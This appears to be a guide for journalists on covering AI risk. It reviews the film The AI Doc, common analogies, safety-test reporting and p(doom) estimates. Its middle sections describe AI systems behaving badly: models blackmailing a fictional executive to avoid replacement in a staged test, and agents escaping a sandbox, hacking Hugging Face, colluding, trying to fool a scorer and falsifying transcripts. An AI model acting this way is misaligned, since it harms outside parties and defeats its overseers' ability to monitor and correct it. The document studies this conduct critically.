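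Leahy claims that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer, employment and civil rights laws already apply to AI. But Leahy was talking about developing AI, and most of those laws govern how people use it. His claim is still wrong in Europe, where the AI Act places duties on developers.

She also wants audiences to know more about the speakers. The film presents Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology as standing between the two camps, but it should have told viewers that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included the messaging of groups worried about existential risk. Viewers should also know that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, as long as they are also told that he was describing how countries might enforce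 an international ban.

In Netflix Junkie's *Daniel Roher's "The AI Doc" Comes With a Warning*, the film's directors define an "apocaloptimist" as someone who looks at all the promise and all the peril and works with others towards a good future. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on RogerEbert.com, likewise values the film for starting a conversation rather than settling one. Starting a conversation is a reasonable aim for a documentary, but it doesn't excuse leaving factual claims unchecked.

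TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* makes the more useful criticism that each side speaks at length without being challenged. If one person says that AI will kill everyone and another says that it will cure everything, a viewer can only choose whom to trust. If Roher had asked the optimists which of the pessimists' premises they rejected, and then asked the pessimists to respond, viewers could have judged the arguments.

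### What the usual comparisons get wrong

When an interviewee in *The AI Doc* warns of a robot uprising, the film cuts to scenes from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, according to Techyes' *The AI Doc or How I Became an Apocaloptimist review*. *The Terminator* quickly conveys the idea that machines might fight people and win. It also suggests that the danger will have a metal skeleton, hate humans, and lose to a brave enough resistance, none of which is part of the argument. The plot is closer to the argument than the imagery is. In the second film, the military computer Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which illustrates the third premise. A reader of the politics newsletter Slow Boring recommended the 2004 film *I, Robot* instead, because its trouble comes from conflicting rules.

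The paperclip maximiser corrects the mistaken idea that an AI must hate people to be dangerous. In the version in The Week's *AI*, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over humanity's resources and removes the people who try to stop it. Readers are unlikely to suspect a paperclip machine of malice, so they learn that an innocent aim can be dangerous.

But the story makes the machine look stupid and its owner careless. Tom Chivers, who has written a book on the AI threat, told The Week that such a system "does exactly what you wanted it to do", though not in the way you wanted. A reader may conclude that more careful wording would solve the problem, or that anything clever enough to conquer the world would understand what its owner meant. Soares uses a genie to separate two problems. Choosing a safe wish is hard, but developers first need a genie that grants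 wishes, and present training may instead produce one that pursues something else.

An AI system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. The podcast The Last Invention explains that when ChatGPT is asked what someone with a grand theory and signs of mania should do, it correctly says that they should get some sleep. But in long conversations with such people, it has sometimes told them that they were chosen geniuses.

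"Grown, not built" is the most accurate of the three comparisons, and Soares and Yudkowsky use a version of it, "grown, not crafted". Readers learn from it that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Kraus explains it using the book's comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its genes will shape its behaviour.

Readers who take the phrase too literally, though, could think that a model is alive, or that it develops by itself while its makers watch. Developers choose the training data and the scoring, and can stop training whenever they like. Leahy added to the confusion by calling our understanding of how models work inside "basically non-existent", although researchers can already interpret parts of them. Dog breeding may be a better comparison. Breeders select for behaviour they can see and get much of what they want, without knowing what each gene does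 or what other traits they have selected along with it.

### Starting from harms that readers accept

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic, proposes starting from harms that readers already accept as real. Piper partly did this in 2018, before she discussed the biological weapon. She described software that predicts which offenders will reoffend and learns the courts' biases from the records it is trained on. Rosie Campbell of CHAI told her that such failures were the larger worry "writ small", because in both cases a system does what its developers told it to do rather than what they wanted.

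A reporter in 2026 could start with flattering chatbots. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings can end up agreeing with someone whose ideas are a symptom of illness. A reader who accepts this account has accepted a small case of the second premise, without any mention of extinction. The reporter can then change one thing at a time, giving the system a job that lasts for months, then a budget and access to other computers, then more skill than the people supervising it. Readers who stop believing the argument will know which step they doubt.

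This approach has two risks. The first is that a story may use people harmed by chatbots only to introduce a larger danger. Those people deserve coverage for their own sake, and such a story would confirm Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present damage. The second is that the familiar example supports only part of the argument. A chatbot that flatters its users shows that training can go wrong, but it is no evidence that a later system would resist being switched off, and the reporter has to tell readers that this further claim needs its own evidence.

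## Reporting safety tests and real incidents

Some of the evidence on how AI systems behave when they have a chance to do harm comes from safety tests, in which researchers stage a situation, usually an invented one, and record what a model does. Since July 2026, evidence has also come from serious incidents, in which AI systems affected real people or computers in a harmful or unintended way. Nobody gets hurt in a test, and the researchers choose what the model can see and do. An incident has victims, and hardly anyone knows what happened for the first few days. Readers who confuse the two will either worry about something that never happened or dismiss a real break-in.

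Safety tests and real incidents are the hardest AI stories to word. A rate from a test means little without a description of the setup, which rarely fits into a headline. The plainest verbs, such as "tried", "wanted" and "escaped", suggest that the model has a mind.

### Verbs that suggest a mind

Anthropomorphism means describing a machine in words for human thought, feeling or intention. In 2023 the Associated Press added guidance on AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. The AP advises journalists not to give AI tools human characteristics or gendered pronouns. This advice works well for feelings, since no reporter needs to write that a chatbot was afraid, but less well for verbs of effort and purpose, which often carry information readers need.

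The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using verbs such as "want" for machines decades before ChatGPT. Someone playing against a chess computer will predict its moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits, and they can do so without assuming that it feels anything. Such assumptions also help predict what AI agents will do. An agent that wants the answers to a test would probably stop once it has them, while one that wants to know how the examiners mark the test would probably keep going. Both descriptions are short, and someone with the agent's records can check which one fits.

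Readers may take "the model wanted to survive" to mean that the model felt dread. Such verbs also tend to leave out the people involved. "The AI escaped," for example, doesn't mention whoever chose the test, built the enclosure and turned off the safeguards.

Experiments give some support to the worry about responsibility. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described an AI system to readers either as an agent or as a tool. The wording changed how human the system seemed and how readers divided responsibility for the art it had helped make. The evidence on trust is weaker. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and some not. Overall, people did not trust the products more when they were described in human terms. Neither experiment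 used a news story about a dangerous model, so they are only a rough guide to how readers respond to one.

A reasonable compromise is to use a verb only when the reporter knows what evidence would show it was wrong. "Tried" requires repeated attempts at the same result. "Lied" requires a false statement and some sign, perhaps in the model's written reasoning, that the model had the correct information. "Escaped" requires a barrier, and readers will assume that nobody asked the model to get past it.

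That last assumption was a problem in July 2026 coverage of an Anthropic model called Mythos. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, mentioned that Mythos had earlier escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and emailed a researcher. A day later, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), also in Fortune, added that Mythos had been instructed to try to break out. Because Mythos was told to try, its escape is evidence only that it was able to break out.

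### The blackmail test of 2025

Anthropic published the best-known safety test in May 2025 in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a long document of test results released with the model. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the card's finding that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" and notes how much media attention it drew. Anthropic then ran a larger version of the test on sixteen models from several developers and published the details in its own *Agentic Misalignment*.

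Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email for an invented company called Summit Bridge. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex with another AI system that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail Johnson, but the researchers left it few other options that might prevent the replacement. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that Johnson's likely successors would make the same decision.

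The researchers varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. For example, they told the model to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a more global outlook. They ran each model a hundred times in each version. The table gives the blackmail rates for seven of the sixteen models.

| Model | Both pressures | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
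| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the models faced both replacement and a conflict over goals, twelve of the sixteen blackmailed someone in more than half of their runs. Six did so when they faced replacement alone, and no model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither pressure. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the conflict over goals. A reporter can therefore give GPT-4.1's blackmail rate only for a specific version of the scenario.

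When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, and gave it two other prohibitions, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. The model still disobeyed a direct instruction in more than a third of its runs.

The models may have recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real job. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real about 107 times, and used blackmail in 59 of those. It wrote that it was in a test about 324 times, and used blackmail in 21. Anthropic concludes that the main figures may understate what models would do in a realistic setting. That could be right, but the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups, so whatever led the model to write "this is real" may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also warns that a model's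 written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its output.

The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two of Anthropic's own models more likely to misbehave, which partly explains Claude's high rates. The high rates for Google's and OpenAI's models are more surprising, since nobody had tuned the scenario to them.

Anthropic's test was comparable to a crash test. Engineers drive a car into a wall to learn what happens to the dummy, and nobody reports the result as the chance of having an accident. Anthropic's test showed that models from several companies could produce a threat nobody had asked for, even after training meant to make them refuse harmful requests. It gave no estimate of how often this would happen in an office, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

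Headline writers had about a dozen words to summarize all this. The BBC and TechCrunch covered the system card in May, and TechCrunch returned to the subject in June. Fortune (2025) also covered the larger study. Its article explained that the setup had limited the models' choices, but its headline did not.

| Headline | What it left out |
|---|---|
| TechCrunch, May: new model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline" | The engineers and their company were fictional |
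| BBC, May: "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | The researchers invented the scenario and left the model few other options |
| TechCrunch, June: most AI models "will resort to blackmail" | No model did so without a threat or a conflict over goals |
| Fortune, June: "up to 96% blackmail rate" when "goals or existence" are under threat | The 96% required both pressures; the highest rate for the threat of replacement alone was 86% |

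TechCrunch's May headline is the most misleading because it reads like a report of a real event at Anthropic's offices. "In staged test, AI models blackmailed fictional executive to avoid replacement" would have been clearer and about as short.

Anthropic used the human vocabulary before reporters did. It defined the behaviour as models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", and the newsletter article *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* repeated "intentionally". Much further down in its report, Anthropic wrote that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". It also suggested a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model that finds an affair and a deadline side by side in a short batch of emails may be inclined to use both. Weiss-Blatt was therefore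 right that *The AI Doc* should have explained how heavily researchers had engineered the test. The film was also right that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and a good account should include both facts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task specifies a program and a known flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally limit hacking because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but some of them got online anyway.

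Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. The fullest outside account came on 26 August from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger incident than most early stories had suggested. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw named in the task could not lead to the flag. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

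Kahn and Forlini wrote of "two of its AI models", which was correct but easy to misread. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, though readers probably pictured just two. Early stories also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, but METR found that it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, nearly all the rest ran on an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

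#### Did the models go rogue?

Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI in both the headline and the opening sentence. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* similarly attributed the word to the company and added that the agent "ran amok". OpenAI's announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and used neither expression. Reporters can choose a stronger word than the company did, but they should present it as their own.

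Whether "rogue" was fair depends on how readers understand it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Nolan that the models had never deviated from the goal OpenAI gave them, but had pursued it in an unexpected way. That was a sensible reading in July, though METR's findings complicate it. The instructions allowed agents to use only the named flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. "Broke the rules of the test" is accurate and only a few words longer than "went rogue".

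Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. The word "rogue" describes only what the models did, as does Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*. No person directed the attack, but people had set the task, reduced the safeguards and built a flawed enclosure. Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. That word suits OpenAI, which didn't mean to attack anyone, but it describes the agents poorly because their steps were far from random.

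Neutral language can also hide responsibility. OpenAI headed its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline contains no mental verbs, but it also omits that OpenAI's software had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was plainer. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* identified the attacker, the victim and the test in nine words. For a general reader, the best headline may be Toohey's (2026) *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, which continues "and hacked a real company". It gives the AI a human motive, but later evidence supported this.

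#### The motive

Most early stories described the motive as stealing the answers. Willison wrote that the model wanted to cheat "by stealing the answers", and The Decoder reported that agents broke in to steal solutions. The writers had good grounds for this, because OpenAI had announced that its models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their work would be scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their effort looking for ways to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have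 got full marks by simply submitting the flags.

The evidence for this motive is good but not overwhelming. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. The model detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When it had to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. A reporter can fairly say that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, but it would go too far to say that they weren't trying to steal answers.

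The correction matters because people rely on automated checks to supervise AI systems. A student who learns to deceive the examiner can cheat on every exam, whereas a stolen answer key helps with only one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the motive was one of five things she had got wrong before the investigation began.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying transcripts always concerned the automated scorer, not people. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reported this finding about the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) was accurate on the numbers and open about the limits of the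 investigation, but it left the finding out. One of its five items was that the agents "tried to cover their tracks", and without the detail about the scorer, readers may think the agents were hiding from people. The detail is only partly reassuring, though, because human investigators would have to read the same falsified records.

Axios also reported that the agents "sacrificed their own". These agents gave up their chance of passing the test and, in some cases, the rest of their runs. The agents used words like "sacrifice" and "permadeath", so journalists can fairly quote them. But a model learns its vocabulary from human writing, and a dramatic sentence isn't evidence of a feeling. The quotations also don't show how often agents wrote like this. When a reader asked about it under the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, an investigator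 replied that excitement seemed common but that the team hadn't studied emotional language systematically. The team had been more likely to look at moments when the agents made a breakthrough.

Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026) went further in its headline than OpenAI's announcement, which supported "cheats" but didn't mention lying. Ó hÉigeartaigh said at the time that he saw no sign of scheming. METR later found agents that had labelled malicious files as routine diagnostics. By August a reporter could have defended "lies" with that example.

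#### What remains unknown

METR's investigators could not experiment on the prototype that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR couldn't establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody can say how far the attack would have gone if they hadn't.

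The review also covered a narrow period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR said the period began on 26 June, though almost everything its investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover events after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, and it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free use of its models but paid no fee. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and it stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart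 from exceptions it noted. One LessWrong commenter was therefore too harsh in arguing that a report produced on such terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But a reporter who writes "independent investigation" should also say who set the questions.

Journalists also need to separate findings from the opinions of the people who made them. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She labelled this a personal view, and it does not appear in METR's report. A headline attributing it to METR would misrepresent one investigator's judgement as a finding.

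### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Over the next two months, three more companies disclosed that their models had got into other people's systems during tests. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) described four cases. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they attacked real systems.

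CNN (August 2026) headlined its story "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". The Indian Express (September 2026) used "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI". "Hacked" is correct in both, because Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The CNN headline also mentions the test. "Breakout" is more doubtful. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, whereas someone had left internet access open to Claude by mistake. Readers who see "breakout" will assume there was a barrier and conclude that the model was more skilful and more determined to leave than a misconfigured test can show.

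Describing the incident only as a "misconfigured test" leaves out the model's part in it. Anthropic found that Claude had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real, and judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment. A complete account of such a case therefore includes both the mistake by the people who set up the network and the model's failure to stop despite the signs. These failures need different fixes, and a story that reports only one will leave readers thinking that the problem is either trivial or beyond anyone's control.

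### Two false alarms

Some readers had already seen similar stories that were wrong. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not readable English, so the bots' messages became repetitive and nearly nonsensical. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. That summer, news outlets around the world ran headlines saying Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

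The second story began in May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator because the operator kept calling off its strikes. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary. The story spread in the first days of June, just after the extinction statement had made AI risk general news. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. Reporters had quoted him accurately, but many published before asking the Air Force whether the simulation had happened.

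These episodes may have made the real incidents harder to report. In 2026 AI agents really did exchange messages that their developers hadn't authorised, in a clipped shorthand that outsiders struggled to read. They also worked around limits people had set for them. Anyone who remembered the corrections of 2017 and 2023 had a reason to wait for another one. Nolan wrote that OpenAI's disclosure sounded more like science fiction than a technical report, and Willison mentioned science fiction in his title.

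Little evidence suggests that disbelief held the story back, however. The victim published its account before the company responsible came forward, and the two then agreed on the main facts. News organisations reported the break-in within hours, and critics of their stories usually complain that the language was too strong. No study seems to have measured whether readers who remembered the false alarms believed the coverage less.

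False alarms have more clearly damaged the vocabulary for reporting real incidents. In 2023 Vice announced that a drone "goes rogue" in a simulation that never took place. Three years later, DW and Scientific American used the same phrase for a real break-in. Readers can't tell from the phrase which event happened, so a headline about a real incident needs a detail the false alarms lacked, such as the victim's name.

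## Reporting the odds of catastrophe and expert disagreement

Anthropic calculated its blackmail rates by counting how often a model made the threat in a hundred runs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, had no such runs to count when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. His estimate became news in September 2026, after a colleague resigned, and reporters soon listed it beside other people's estimates, most of which were answers to different questions.

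### What a p(doom) figure is

Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), from the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. Axios defined it as a best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, and said that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

A p(doom) is a personal judgement. Other probabilities can be worked out by counting, as when an insurer uses the number of houses that burned down last year to estimate the chance of a fire. Some come from a tested theory, as when an engineer calculates how often two independent pumps will fail together. Neither method works for p(doom), because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and no accepted theory predicts what one would do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives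 one himself, told CNN that anybody who does so "is really just making a wild guess".

Judgement can still be informative. Events that a good forecaster calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and anyone can check this after a few hundred questions. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so the best available evidence is the forecaster's record on related questions. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025 by a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their record is a reason to take their forecasts of next year's benchmarks seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about catastrophe.

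A single number also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. One researcher may reach 10% by estimating each step of the argument, while another may say 10% because the danger seems unlikely but too likely to ignore. Reporters can find out which by asking how the person got the number and what would make them halve it.

### Three estimates of different things

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave three estimates in close succession. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A reader could easily mistake these for three answers to the same question and conclude that Amodei is the most worried.

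Only Hubinger's estimate has both a defined outcome and a deadline. Hinton's has a defined outcome, but reports differ on the deadline. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gave it as three decades, while Axios gave none. PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's p(doom) table lists Hinton at over 50%. Hinton has given that figure as his own impression, and a lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree.

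Amodei put the chance of a bad outcome from AI at 25% on stage in September 2025, after saying that he hated the term p(doom). He gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no room for a mixed result, so he was probably making a rough split. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which Amodei hadn't said. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached the number to job losses and security risks instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier wording, that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That would be far worse than unemployment, but people could survive it.

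Averaging the three estimates, with Hinton at 15% and Hubinger at 10%, gives about 17%. That average isn't the probability of any event, because the estimates describe different events, like the chance of rain tomorrow and the chance of a flood this century. Also, Hinton's lower figure already reflects other researchers' opinions, so an average would count some of those opinions twice.

Even one person's estimates aren't interchangeable when they cover different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, at 46%. In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, of most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and of humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that same period at 46%. A reporter could accurately quote any of the three, and each would give readers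 a different impression of how worried he was.

Estimates may also be conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI that puts the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Omitting that condition turns a warning about inaction into a prediction that humanity will probably be extinct within three years.

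### One in ten a decade, or one in a hundred a year

Risk estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare when converted to annual risks. Suppose the risk is the same every year, r. To get through ten years, humanity has to get through each of them, so a 10% risk over the decade means that (1 − r)^10 = 0.9. That makes r equal to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

| Who | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate | Yearly risk, if constant |
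|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.05% |
| Hinton, as quoted by The Conversation | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% | 33% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Impossible to calculate |

If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's 10% to 20% within thirty years implies a lower annual risk than Hubinger's "over 10%". That assumption simplifies the comparison, but Hubinger presumably thinks the risk is lower next year than in 2035, because he is worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. A reporter who wrote "Hubinger sees a 1% chance of extinction next year" would be attributing to him a forecast he didn't make.

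The two wordings also feel very different. "One in ten within ten years" is frightening because most readers expect to be alive in ten years. "About 1% a year" sounds like an ordinary risk, and is roughly the chance that a 60-year-old American dies within the year. But everyone on Earth would share this risk. Averaged over the possible outcomes, 1.05% of the world's population is about 87 million deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. The decade figure should come first, since it is what Hubinger said, and the yearly one can follow for scale.

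People's own estimates also depend on the format. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was around 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Estimates that change this much with the answer format can't reflect settled beliefs, so reporters have good reason to give the public familiar risks for comparison.

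Headlines often omit the time frame. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included "in the next 10 years", but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no time frame. Both headlines also merge two statements. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, then that he put the chance at over 10%, so "more than 10% chance AI could" expresses the uncertainty twice. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was the time frame given by Jacob Coxon, the colleague who resigned. Hubinger's runs until 2036.

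### The Boeing comparison

Axios used an analogy to show how a 10% risk sounds outside AI labs. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the company's next generation of planes has a 10% chance of disaster, and that nobody at Boeing has worked out how to prevent it.

Much of this is fair. Hubinger leads safety research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported his admission that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. The comparison correctly places the danger in the next generation of models, without suggesting that today's Claude is about to kill anyone. It also leads readers to ask why a company that believes this keeps building AI.

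The comparison fails because aviation risks can be estimated from flight records and tests, while Hubinger was giving a judgement about a machine nobody has built. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and engineers test aircraft parts until they break. Under American guidance, a manufacturer is expected to show that a failure able to destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If Boeing's safety chief said one in ten, other engineers could examine the evidence, and it would have to be damning. The true risk from AI could be much lower than 10%, or much higher, and a reader who thinks of aviation statistics will take the number too literally.

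Passengers also think about the risk of one flight, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a whole technology over ten years. Passengers can choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of extinction, so the comparison is too lenient on AI companies in this respect. It is too harsh in another, because Boeing could remove the danger by grounding its own aircraft, but if Anthropic stopped, its competitors could still build a superintelligence that killed everyone. The comparison is therefore a better argument for stopping the whole industry than for stopping one company.

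### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys put the same question to many people, including those reporters never call. The survey journalists quote most is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% according to AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey.

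One version of the question asked how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a few high answers pull it up. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 23%. A reporter who wants the typical researcher's view should use the median. The question also included disempowerment, so it is wrong to write that "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction."

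Other respondents saw different versions of the question. Adding a limit of 100 years barely changed the answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Respondents who were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

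Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting. For example, the respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of those with a million-dollar prize, but it took about three. This error shows that people who know how to build AI systems can still misjudge where those systems will be in a few years, but it doesn't show that their estimates of the chance of extinction are too low.

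Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the researchers who refused to take part in the survey, objecting that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the results would overstate the field's worry. Nobody knows how many did, so the headline would have been better with "may exaggerate" instead of "exaggerates".

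In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, rather than asking for probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final data are about 4% of those invited.

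The 3% from London and the 5% from Grace's survey aren't comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability that a typical respondent gave. Someone could think extinction is 10% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists another 4% under "alignment and control" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and says that this larger group complicates the headline number.

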